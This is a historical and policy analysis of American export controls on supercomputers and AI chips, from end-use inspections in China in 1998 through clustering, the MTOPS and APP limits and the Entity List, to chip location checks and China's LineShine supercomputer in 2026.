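- Nobody could inspect a computer more than six months after it arrived.

A senior Commerce official said that the American commercial attaché was present at the checks. Even so, a buyer under these terms could expect plenty of warning before a check, and could move the computer anywhere in China after six months at the declared address.

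The agreement applied only to computers shipped after 25 June 1998 whose end use the Chinese government had certified. Most exports to China needed no licence and so had no certificate. By 12 November, officials had completed one visit and had one more pending. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department planned to tell exporters to ask for certificates, but the Chinese office that issued them reportedly had a staff of five.

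The committee called the agreement useless and recommended a law requiring open verification. If China did not cooperate, the United States would refuse some licences and lower the performance limit for sales there. The administration replied that no country would accept visits without notice. In October 1999 Congress told the President to seek a more open system, but in 2002 Garcia testified that Chinese authorities were still denying access to advanced computers with possible military uses.

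### Why a visit shows location and not use

Inspectors could confirm that a computer was at the right address, which had some value because it showed that nobody had moved it to a weapons laboratory. An inspector who knew computers could also have counted the processors and caught an illegal upgrade, but Commerce gave its inspectors no computer training.

A computer looks the same from the outside whatever program it runs. A buyer who expects an inspection can delete a program beforehand or run a harmless one while the inspector watches. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used.

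To find out what the computer had run, inspectors would have had to read its internal records. The usage log is the easiest to check, since it lists who ran which program and for how long. But users choose the names of their programs. If the monsoon forecast took five hours a day, an inspector in New Delhi would still have had to account for the other 19, and a list of program names could not prove what the computer had done in that time.

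The next step is to read the programs. Many civilian and military programs solve similar equations, so an inspector would need specialists who could tell what a long and perhaps poorly documented program was for. The same program may model a car crash or a weapon depending on its input data, so the specialists would often need that data too, and a cheating buyer would remove it first.

The records might also be false or incomplete. The buyer's system administrator could edit a log, or start the computer from another disk so that the usual software recorded nothing. The standard safeguards plan required the buyer's software to protect the logs against tampering, but the buyer's own staff were the people most able to tamper with them.

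GAO concluded that it was possible to verify how a computer was used, but that doing so would be costly and intrusive and require expert analysis. Honest buyers also had reason to object, since an oil company would not want a foreign government reading its exploration data, and a government would object even more strongly to inspectors reading its files.

By 1998 Commerce did little to check how exported computers were used. Its officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and monitored no computers remotely, although safeguards plans could provide for both. They said monitoring the plans was ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

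The fall in licensing after 1996 probably made this easier to accept, because safeguards plans came with licences. The manufacturers' engineers also understood the machines, while Commerce's inspectors did not. But nobody without a stake in the sale was checking what the computers ran, and an exporter that found a violation would have to report its own customer and risk losing later sales.

### Tags, recorders and expiring software

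The Cox Committee also examined ways for the equipment itself to collect the evidence. It drew on a 1996 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which proposed attaching electronic tags to exported goods. Each tag would use satellite positioning, encryption and a radio link to report the object's location. Tags on smart machinery might also report how it was used, such as whether a machine tool had made parts resembling aircraft components. Early versions were already monitoring nuclear materials.

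Engineers had several other safeguards for computers under development in 1994 and expected to start testing them within two years.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled-execution Unix | The operating system runs only programs that someone has approved in advance | Suits a bank or weather centre, but not researchers who write new programs every week |
| "Black box" recorder | A device inside the computer keeps a permanent record, like an aircraft's flight recorder | Someone still has to collect the record and interpret it |
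| "Meltdown" software | The computer stops working unless the manufacturer updates it at fixed times | The buyer might replace the operating system |
| Automated auditing | Software searches large logs for the few events worth a closer look | Depends on honest logs |

The black box made records harder to falsify, because the computer's owner could not easily rewrite them. Meltdown software would not have identified weapons work, but it would have given the seller continuing leverage. If China blocked an inspection, the manufacturer could have withheld the next update. Under the 1998 agreement, by contrast, the United States lost its right to request an inspection after six months.

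None of these safeguards had proved to be at once cheap, sensitive enough to detect most illegal use, and hard for a determined opponent to defeat. Experts doubted that manufacturers would adopt them widely. RAND also warned that tagging would work only if every seller took part, because buyers would otherwise choose untagged goods. It also said that tags should never be the only check.

Commerce never replaced the paper safeguards plan. The federal regulations that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026 still require one for some exports of high-performance computers.

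### Locating AI chips and checking their work

The idea of tagging returned with AI chips, which are small, valuable and easy to smuggle. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill's original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before export. Exporters would have to tell the department if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, said it had built location software that its customers could choose to install.

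A chip does not need satellite positioning to show roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time for the round trip sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows, so a distant chip cannot appear to be nearby. However, a chip in its permitted location may appear too far away if its network is slow, and the method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses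 it to answer from a computer next to the server.

This location check would do what the embassy visits did, but for every chip and as often as the government liked. It would have caught a computer that left its declared address in the seventh month. But the government would learn no more than it did from a visit about what the chip was computing or for whom. A customer in another country can also rent a chip that has never moved, and for rented chips the cloud provider's customer records would matter more.

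Workload attestation is meant to show what a computer ran, which inspectors could not determine. Some recent AI chips can already calculate a hash of the software loaded at start-up. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hash, and a remote verifier compares it with the hash of an approved version. If the owner substitutes a different program, the hashes will not match, and the owner cannot forge the signature without the chip's key.

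The verifier still has to know what the approved software can do. The hash of a weather model with fixed functions would let the verifier infer a good deal about what the computer is calculating, much as controlled-execution Unix would have. The verifier could infer almost nothing from the hash of a general programming tool, because its user can compute anything with it. For such a tool, inspectors would need to record the particular calculation, and someone would have to examine it.

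In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how large AI models are trained. During training, chips would occasionally log a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would later show inspectors its training data and code, and they would repeat short stretches of the training, using a small fraction of the original computing power, to see whether the results matched the hashes. The inspectors would not have to trust the developer's logs, but they would still need access to some of its most valuable secrets and assurance that no unrecorded chips had done other work.

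The same approach could in principle apply to a physical simulation if the owner handed over the program and inputs. A weapons laboratory would refuse, so the method is more useful for owners who want to prove their work is innocent than for those with something to hide.

Buyers may also resist the hardware itself. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, made for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. In 1986 India raised much the same objection to surprise inspections, but only American and Japanese companies could sell it a supercomputer then.

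## Updating the controls as computing became cheap

Goodman and colleagues advised the government in 1995 to review its threshold at least once a year. From 1998 officials reviewed the limits about every six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. GAO counted seven changes to the controls between 1993 and January 2002. Over eleven years, the limit for sales to countries such as China rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS.

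The table gives the rating above which an exporter needed an individual licence, alongside ordinary machines from about the same time. The 1991 and 1994 limits covered most countries, and the later ones applied to tier 3. The dates are those of the announcements, except for 2006. Most of the later limits come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the Pentium III figure comes from the Arms Control Association.

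| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Ordinary machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Office computer of 1998: 408 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Pentium III desktop: about 1,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Fastest mass-market processor: 3,000 to 4,000 |
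| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | New desktop of 2004: 6,000 to 12,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Fast processor expected by the end of 2007: 0.04 weighted teraflops |

The limit hardly rose when measured in ordinary machines. In 1998 the civilian limit equalled about 17 office computers, and in 2004 the limit of 190,000 MTOPS equalled between 16 and 32 new desktops. Some of those desktops would have needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit.

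A given weapons calculation takes the same amount of computing in any year. The Cox Committee thought computers between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS useful for two-dimensional models of a warhead. By the end of 2000 a military buyer in China could order any computer in that range without a licence, unless the exporter knew that the work involved nuclear weapons or missiles.

### Faster ordinary processors

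In August 2000, manufacturers expected to sell a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn and eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS early the next year. The Clinton administration set the new limit just above that rating, at 28,000 MTOPS.

Officials asked manufacturers what they would be producing within about six months and set the limit to match, so that the rules would not lag behind the products. Jeffrey Phillips of GAO described this practice at a March 2001 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001). Goodman and colleagues had assumed that a computer became uncontrollable about two years after it first went on sale, but by 2000 the government was lifting controls on computers that were not yet on sale.

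The licensing limits rose faster than the level for ten-day notices, because Congress required a 180-day wait before any increase in the notice level. When the notice level of 28,000 MTOPS took effect on 26 February 2001, the licensing limit was already 85,000. Congress had meanwhile shortened the wait to 60 days, and on 20 March the notice level also rose to 85,000. This in practice ended the ten-day reviews, because any computer above that level needed a licence anyway.

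Exporters submitted more than 3,700 notices between February 1998 and September 2000. The agencies required licence applications for 204 of the proposed sales and did not approve 165 of those, though they formally refused only 12. Commerce and Defense officials thought this small share showed that the reviews were of little use. GAO could not determine whether they were right, because nobody had assessed what harm the 165 sales might have done.

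Some experts wanted the limit to update automatically. Sandia National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory, suggested that Commerce determine every six months which American processors had entered mass production, and set the limit at a multiple of one such processor. Manufacturers would first have had to sell a minimum number in the United States, perhaps 100 or 500. Another proposal was to require licences only for computers fast enough to join the Top 500, a public list of the world's most powerful machines. A government official objected to GAO that an index based on sales ignored national security. The objection was correct, but the administration was already adjusting the limit to follow the market, without an automatic rule.

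### Upgrades after sale

Buyers could still add processors to a computer after delivery. A four-slot computer using the new processor of late 2000 was rated at 6,100 MTOPS with one processor and about 24,000 with four. The limit of 12,500 that the administration announced for military buyers in February 2000 would have let the one-processor version through and stopped the four-processor one.

The government could have rated every computer as if its processor slots were full, an option the 1998 Stanford study had discussed. Critics replied that such a rule would be hard to apply consistently. An owner could also install faster next-generation processors later, so the rating would reflect only the computer's maximum performance with the chips on sale at the time.

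Upgrades mattered less as the limit rose. From 2002 a buyer in tier 3 could order a 32-processor computer outright and had little reason to add processors one board at a time.

### Clustering

A buyer who needs more processors than one cabinet can hold can add more cabinets. Clustering links separate computers by a network so that a programmer can divide a problem among them and they can exchange results as they work. By 2000 researchers were building clusters from personal computers, standard network equipment and free software, including one at the Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country.

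In May 1999 Commerce's technical advisers reported that clusters built from readily available parts had ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore confirmed the figure in February 2000 and warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". It estimated that linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that China and India had people who could link computers in this way. Six months after Livermore's warning, the administration set the limit for a single computer at 28,000 MTOPS.

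In December 2000 GAO concluded that the control system was "ineffective" because it applied to individual machines and could not stop a country from linking many uncontrolled ones. The President's reports to Congress that year discussed clustering but did not mention that clusters already exceeded the new limits. The August one covered only 22 of the 172 military applications that the 1998 Stanford study found running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

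GAO recommended that a panel of experts look for a better system, and that the Defense Department work out how to respond if other countries gained militarily from American computers. Commerce and Defense accepted GAO's account of clustering but rejected both proposals. They said they were already studying these questions but provided no evidence when GAO asked for it.

However, a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was less useful than a single computer with the same rating. Clusters were harder to run than to build. Operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between the computers, disks and archives, and without a manufacturer's software they did much of this by hand. Livermore thought this would be less of an obstacle in China and India, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap.

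The type of problem mattered more. Clusters do well on work that divides into independent pieces, such as testing thousands of separate designs. In a tightly coupled problem, each piece needs new results from its neighbours at every step. Weather models are tightly coupled because air moves from one region into the next.

Suppose a model divides a cube of air into 500 points along each side, or 125 million points in all, and several computers each handle a block of it. At every step, each computer must send its neighbours the values at the points on the faces where their blocks touch. With eight computers, each block has 250 points a side, and about 1 per cent of its points lie on a shared face. With 1,000 computers, each block has 50 points a side, and about 12 per cent of the points in an inner block lie on a shared face. As a cluster grows, its computers therefore spend more of their time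 waiting for the network.

Supercomputers also divide problems among many processors, but the links between them are much faster. The government could have tried to control the links instead. Officials and manufacturers told GAO that ordinary network equipment was cheap and available worldwide, and that only some proprietary high-end products were controllable.

Livermore estimated that clusters of ordinary parts performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. If this means a third of the speed for the same rating, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster did the work of a supercomputer rated at about 23,000, which was below the new limit. In that case, GAO's comparison of 70,000 with 28,000 overstated how far clusters had exceeded the controls. Phillips told the senators that 70,000 was roughly the most that mass-market parts could achieve, and that people had reached higher levels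 with proprietary or export-controlled parts.

The agencies never agreed on how much clustering mattered. In 2002 the State Department argued that it had made supercomputers impossible to control effectively, although an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had found that clusters did not match single machines. GAO cited clusters in 2000 as proof that the controls failed, but in 2002 it objected that a higher limit would let countries of concern avoid having to build them. GAO's two points can both be true, because controls that can't prevent a calculation may still make it slower and less reliable.

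### Resale

Licensing depended on the country named in the export papers, so a buyer in tier 3 could buy through a dealer in another country, as the Changsha institute had done through Hong Kong. In January 2001 the Clinton administration merged tiers 1 and 2, which gave Hong Kong the same treatment as Western Europe. A company in Hong Kong could now import a computer of any rating without an individual licence, while a company on the mainland needed a licence for any computer above 85,000 MTOPS.

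Ending the ten-day reviews made resale harder to detect. Susan Westin, who led GAO's work on international trade, told the senators that the government would have to rely more on sellers to know their customers, and that experience suggested this reliance might be misplaced.

### Pressure from manufacturers

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began in August 2001, when the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, wrote to the Bush administration to ask for a higher limit. Industry representatives told defence officials that computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. One Itanium was rated at about 6,500 MTOPS, and a computer with 32 of them came close to 190,000. The representatives also said that China was the important long-term market and that foreign competitors would take it if the limit was not raised.

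The President's report to Congress named ten companies that would make such computers. GAO contacted all ten in the spring of 2002 and found that only Unisys was making them. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter of the year. Commerce had not checked the forecast with a study of foreign availability. Its officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources for such studies.

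The sales at stake were small. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year. In 2004, all American exports of computers and components to China came to $780 million, about 3 per cent of the industry's exports.

Manufacturers worried more about future sales. They also argued that exports served national security, because the armed forces increasingly bought commercial computers and export earnings helped to pay for the next generation of military equipment. John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, had opposed the exports while in office. Senator Robert Bennett told the March 2001 hearing that Hamre had changed his mind because he feared that American firms would fall behind and leave the Pentagon dependent on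 a foreign supplier. Phillips called the concern legitimate but said that American companies still held a strong share of the market. Tier 3 had accounted for only 5 or 6 per cent of their sales a few years earlier.

The manufacturers' forecast was wrong for 2002, but two years later 16 to 32 new desktops together matched the rating of the promised machine. GAO's stronger complaint was that the President's report did not examine what China or Russia could do with computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS, which met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

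The American increases also strained relations with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2000 the United States persuaded them to accept a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, and a month later it raised its own limit to 85,000 without them. Senator Fred Thompson said that the allied officials he had met thought the United States hypocritical because it complained that Wassenaar was too loose and then exceeded its limits. In August 2002 the other members' limit was still 28,000. That December they agreed to 190,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006).

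### Why Congress kept the controls

On 10 January 2001, ten days before he left office, President Clinton proposed ending almost all controls on computer hardware. He argued that there was no longer a meaningful standard for deciding which machines to control. He kept the controls only because the 1998 defence act required them, and recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal that part of the act.

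Two outside studies published over the next few months supported much of this. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called for ending the hardware controls. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought controls on software would work better than controls based on MTOPS. Clinton also wanted to shift attention to software, but GAO pointed out that nobody had yet identified or developed the new controls. Most officials and manufacturers who spoke to GAO believed that secrecy rules, export controls or commercial rights already protected whatever software could be protected, and that anyone could download the programs that ran clusters.

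Thompson, who chaired the March hearing, accepted that MTOPS might be a poor measure. But he objected that the administration had not assessed the military uses of the computers or the effect on national security, as the law required. "We are flying blind," he said. He also thought delay was useful even if every country would eventually get the machines. Otherwise, he asked, why not sell them to Saddam Hussein now and keep the profit?

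Bennett answered that France, Japan, Germany and China itself made processors like those the United States was trying to control. He read out a press release from Juno Online Services, an internet company that planned to use its subscribers' idle computers and estimated that together they would outperform the world's fastest supercomputer. If a company could sell computing power over the internet, a foreign government could use it without importing a machine.

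Thompson said he thought Congress had only until the following day to act on the new limit of 85,000, and the limit took effect on schedule. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 provisions.

The controls probably survived because keeping them caused so little trouble. The President could raise the limit whenever manufacturers complained, so most exporters had little need for a repeal. Members of Congress who distrusted China, or the executive branch's judgement of it, kept a law that required the President to explain each change. Voting for repeal would have meant accepting responsibility for exports whose military effect nobody had assessed. The requirement outlasted the dispute, and in June 2016 the President still had to send Congress a report before raising the limit, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary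 Agreements Implementation* (2016).

### Giving up ordinary clusters

The Defense and Energy Departments reassessed the controls in 2004 and tried to identify the computers that the government could still control. They settled on proprietary machines at the top of the market, especially those with vector processors. A Pentagon official had earlier told GAO that the department worried about these computers because they could solve military problems that clusters could not. Industry experts put the market for them at about 300 a year.

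In April 2006, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) replaced MTOPS as the American measure of computer performance for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula had treated computers built from many cheap processors like special-order machines that mattered more to national security. The bureau set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already on the Top 500 list.

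APP gives a vector processor three times the weight of an ordinary one, so a vector computer reached that limit at a peak of about 0.8 trillion operations per second, and a computer with ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion. ASCI Red, the first machine the Energy Department bought for maintaining warheads without tests, ran at 3 trillion. Its rating would have been 0.9, so it would still have needed a licence, but a computer five-sixths as fast would not have. The bureau also abolished the separate section of its regulations on high-performance computers and expected fewer licence applications.

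The limits have since risen. In 2006 a company needed no licence to give many tier 1 countries the know-how for using a computer rated 0.75 or less. By May 2024 the corresponding limit for sharing it with those countries' citizens was 500, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

### From computers to chips

By 2022 Washington was most concerned about computers used to train AI models, for which APP was a poor measure. On 7 October 2022 the bureau introduced controls on the chips themselves. An exporter needed a licence to send China a chip that exceeded two limits, one on its processing power and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips.

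The processing measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. APP does not count 8-bit operations at all. The limit on data exchange between chips dealt with clustering, because thousands of chips need fast links to work on one problem.

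Chips were also easier to control than the computers of the 1990s. A few companies designed the most advanced ones, and very few factories could make them. The rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, which reduced the old problem of foreign suppliers.

The same rules required a licence to supply even a less powerful chip if the exporter knew it was for a supercomputer in China. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. For a system built from ordinary processors, 100 petaflops is about 40,000 times the 2006 limit. The definition counts all the computing within that space, so a buyer can't avoid it by linking many small machines in one hall.

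Manufacturers soon designed products to fit the new limits. Nvidia made versions of its leading chips for China that exchanged data more slowly, much as Chinese buyers in the 1990s had ordered computers rated just below 2,000 MTOPS. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the limit on data exchange and added one on processing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the controls to more than 40 other countries, partly to prevent resale.

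The country tiers returned briefly in January 2025, when the Biden administration published a plan that divided countries into three groups and capped the number of advanced chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration announced that May that it would withdraw the plan. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

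In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 740* still contained the old licence exception for computers, along with two newer ones for advanced chips. Under one of the newer exceptions, an exporter must notify the bureau before shipping certain less powerful chips and wait for an answer, a procedure similar to the ten-day notice of 1998.

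## Judging whether the controls slowed weapons programmes

The history of the limits shows which computers American companies could sell, but not what happened to anyone's warheads, the main public reason for the limits. Weapons laboratories keep their progress secret, so most of the public evidence concerns the computers.

A control on computers could affect a weapons programme in three ways. It could prevent a weapon, if the designers needed a calculation they never managed to run. It could delay one, if they ran the calculation years later than they would have with free access to American machines. Or it could use up more resources, if they finished on time but spent more money, or more of their best mathematicians' time, getting round the shortage.

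Evidence that the controls prevented weapons work would be a design that a laboratory gave up because it lacked computing power. Delay is harder to establish because it requires comparing when a programme reached a milestone with when it would have done so without the controls. A historian could estimate the second date from records of calculations waiting for a machine, or by comparing the programme with a similar one that had faster computers. Higher costs would appear in budgets, staff lists and the prices that middlemen charged.

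Analysts can also easily credit the controls with delays that had other causes. A state with little money or few test results makes slow progress whatever computers it has.

The most direct public observation is the 1987 finding that scientists at Soreq in Israel could not yet carry out their calculations. It is evidence of a computing shortage at one laboratory in one year, but not of how long the shortage lasted or how the scientists responded.

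### The Soviet record

Goodman and colleagues wrote in 1995 that Cold War controls on powerful computers had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations", with few examples of countries of concern secretly acquiring a Western machine and using it.

Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, put the number of Cray Research's main line of computers in use at just over 300, and Intel's parallel machines at 300 to 400. Each model came from a single manufacturer and took a lot of work to install, so the machines were fairly easy to track. Goodman and colleagues also gave much of the credit to the companies, which turned away suspect customers for fear of prosecution and bad publicity.

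Smugglers did supply the Soviet Union with other controlled goods, including smaller computers and machine tools that helped make its submarines quieter. In late 1983, customs officers in Sweden and West Germany seized Soviet-bound parts of an American VAX, a computer well below the supercomputer class.

The public record includes only discovered shipments, so the number of known cases is a minimum. The true number for supercomputers was probably still small, because a stolen Cray needed spare parts and engineers that were hard to find outside the company. But even a complete record could show only that the machines stayed out of Soviet hands, not that this slowed Soviet weapons programmes.

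The 1994 paper is unusually useful on that question because three of its five authors were Russian, and one of them, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the weapons laboratory that later bought the IBM computers.

The authors agreed that Soviet computers lagged badly. Soviet factories could not reliably make chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western microprocessors had over a million. The El'brus 2 of 1985, one of the few recent Soviet designs to reach series production, ran at 125 million instructions per second, while the Cray-1 had offered 160 million floating-point operations per second in 1976. The units differ, but the gap was roughly nine years.

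It is unclear how much of this gap the Western controls caused. The authors mainly blamed cumbersome political and economic structures and the weak Soviet chip industry. CoCom restricted chipmaking equipment, so it probably contributed to that weakness. However, the authors added that security policy on both sides had isolated the Soviet industry, and that Soviet developers were not allowed to use Western components. A weapons designer at Arzamas-16 in 1985 might well have used a Soviet computer even without CoCom.

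Soviet scientists made up for slow machines by putting great effort into models, algorithms and system software that suited those machines. The Russian authors considered this "very successful for high-priority applications", which presumably included nuclear weapons. Their American co-authors recorded this judgement as the Russians' opinion and noted that little about the methods had appeared in the West.

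The Russian scientists had some reason to exaggerate, since their paper proposed joint projects to which Russia would contribute these methods. Arzamas-16 also went to considerable trouble a few years later to get faster computers, so its scientists cannot have thought clever programming could fully replace them. Still, the Soviet Union had built an advanced arsenal using its own computers. Its designers could test when they could not calculate, and they went on testing until 1990.

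The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that the controls made weapons work take more of skilled mathematicians' time, and possibly require extra tests. It is poor evidence that the controls delayed the weapons programme, and it is evidence that they did not prevent weapons development.

### Home-built computers in India and China

Opponents of the controls argued that a country that was denied a supercomputer would learn to build its own. India and China did build their own, but for a long time those machines used foreign processors.

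| Computer | Country | Speed | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM, as of 1998 | India | About 2,000 MTOPS | American (British in early versions) |
| Galaxy and Dawning, as of 1998 | China | About 2,500 MTOPS at first | American |
| Tianhe-2, 2013 | China | 34 petaflops | American |
| Sunway TaihuLight, 2016 | China | 93 petaflops | Chinese |
| LineShine, 2026 | China | 2,198 petaflops | Chinese |

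The 1998 figures are estimates that GAO collected from American officials and specialists. The later figures are scores on Linpack, the test used to rank the Top 500 supercomputers.

India built its early PARAM machines from transputers, small British processors with built-in links that let a designer join hundreds of them together. By the early 1990s manufacturers had made more than a million, and the main distributor had an office in India. Goodman and colleagues concluded in 1994 that nobody could easily control transputers. A large machine also needed an operating system and tools to divide a problem among its processors, and developing these was harder and took far longer than assembling the hardware.

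By 1998 India's PARAM supercomputer used American microprocessors and was about as fast as five ordinary office computers. Until the sanctions of that May, a civilian buyer in India could import an American machine more than three times as fast as PARAM without an individual licence.

However, 2,000 MTOPS lay within the range that the Energy Department thought would help India make better use of its new test results. Refusing to sell a Cray to the institute in Bangalore had not kept India below that range.

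China's position was similar. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, built the Galaxy series of supercomputers. Outside estimates put the newest Galaxy at about 10,000 MTOPS, but it still ran on Western processors. Chinese software lagged further behind than the hardware.

It is harder to show that denial caused these projects. India started PARAM during its long dispute with Washington over supercomputers, so the refusals probably motivated it. But denial alone was not enough to produce strong home-built machines. The Soviet Union had faced the strictest controls for the longest time, yet GAO reported that Russia lagged. An Energy Department official said Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and observers put it 3 to 10 years behind the West. Russian builders lacked money and customers.

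China also kept building supercomputers after the controls loosened. The newest Galaxy appeared in 1997, when Chinese buyers could already import dozens of American computers. Chinese planners apparently wanted their own industry regardless of whether the United States would sell to them.

The controls influenced which goods India and China bought. The United States and its partners restricted complete supercomputers much more tightly than ordinary processors, so both countries imported the processors and did the assembly and programming themselves, which took time and effort.

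### Chinese laboratories on the Entity List

In February 1997 the Commerce Department began publishing the Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive specified goods without a licence. On 30 June the Bureau of Export Administration added Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, along with nuclear sites in India, Pakistan and Israel. It also added the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, and named the academy's computing centre in Sichuan and its institute of computational mathematics in Beijing.

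Once a laboratory was listed, exporters needed a licence to send it any item that American export rules covered, including parts for a personal computer, so the performance threshold no longer mattered. They also could not plausibly say, as Silicon Graphics had, that they did not recognise a weapons laboratory by its official name.

The academy continued to obtain American chips. Lin and Strumpf (2023), in the Wall Street Journal article *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, found in Chinese procurement documents that it had bought processors made by companies such as Intel and Nvidia at least a dozen times since 2020. Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans* reports that it bought them from resellers in China. The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program*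 (2023) adds that it probably also used shell companies.

The Journal found at least 34 of the academy's research papers from the previous decade that mentioned using American semiconductors. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven of them concerned maintaining the stockpile.

This is strong evidence that the listing did not keep American chips out of Chinese weapons research, but weaker evidence of how much the academy depended on them. A dozen purchases would be few for a large laboratory, so the academy may have got most of its computing elsewhere, or the documents may record only some of what it bought.

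### The supercomputing centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) named the institutions that ran China's largest supercomputers: the National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres, in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American processors and boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. Officials wrote that these machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", a regulatory category that ranges from research to warhead maintenance.

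The committee that decides listings needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, but it did not publish those facts. The 2015 listing is therefore good evidence of what American officials thought at the time, but only moderate evidence of what the computers did. The listing also came late, because Tianhe-2 had led the Top 500 since 2013 and the American chips were already running in the world's fastest computer. The government did not ban further sales outright, but promised to review licence applications case by case.

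TOP500's *June 2016* (2016) ranked China's Sunway TaihuLight first, replacing another Chinese machine. It ran at 93 petaflops on processors designed and made in China. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, wrote that the machine ended any remaining speculation that China needed Western technology to compete at the top.

TaihuLight appeared only sixteen months after the 2015 listing. Designing a new processor usually takes several years, so TaihuLight's engineers had almost certainly started long before. The listing may have confirmed that they had chosen sensibly, but it can't have been the reason they began.

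In June 2019 the US government added Sugon, the company behind the Dawning computers, to its Entity List, along with three related firms and a computing institute in Wuxi. According to *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*, a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the government also had to add four aliases that the defence university had used since 2015. Buyers can get around the list by adopting new names.

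The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) covered the centre in Wuxi that housed TaihuLight, three more centres in Jinan, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou, and three Chinese chip designers. This time officials said they would presume that export licences should be refused, on the grounds that the seven supported China's military, its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction. They did not say which, if any, had done nuclear work, so the 2021 notice is weaker evidence of weapons simulation than the 2015 one.

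Five years later, the Shenzhen centre had the fastest computer on the Top500 list. Ling (2026), in *China’s LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings*, describes LineShine as the first Chinese machine to lead since TaihuLight. Popa (2026), in *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*, reports that it contains no Nvidia, AMD or Intel chips. Its builders completed it despite both the listing and the October 2022 rules on chips for Chinese supercomputers.

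LineShine kept first place in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). El Capitan, in second place, belongs to Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. LineShine also led on HPCG, a test that depends more than Linpack on moving data quickly and so comes closer to many physical simulations.

The same ranking included 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones. Operators choose whether to submit their machines, so the Chinese figure may be too low. Even so, one record-breaking computer does not prove that China has plenty of computing power.

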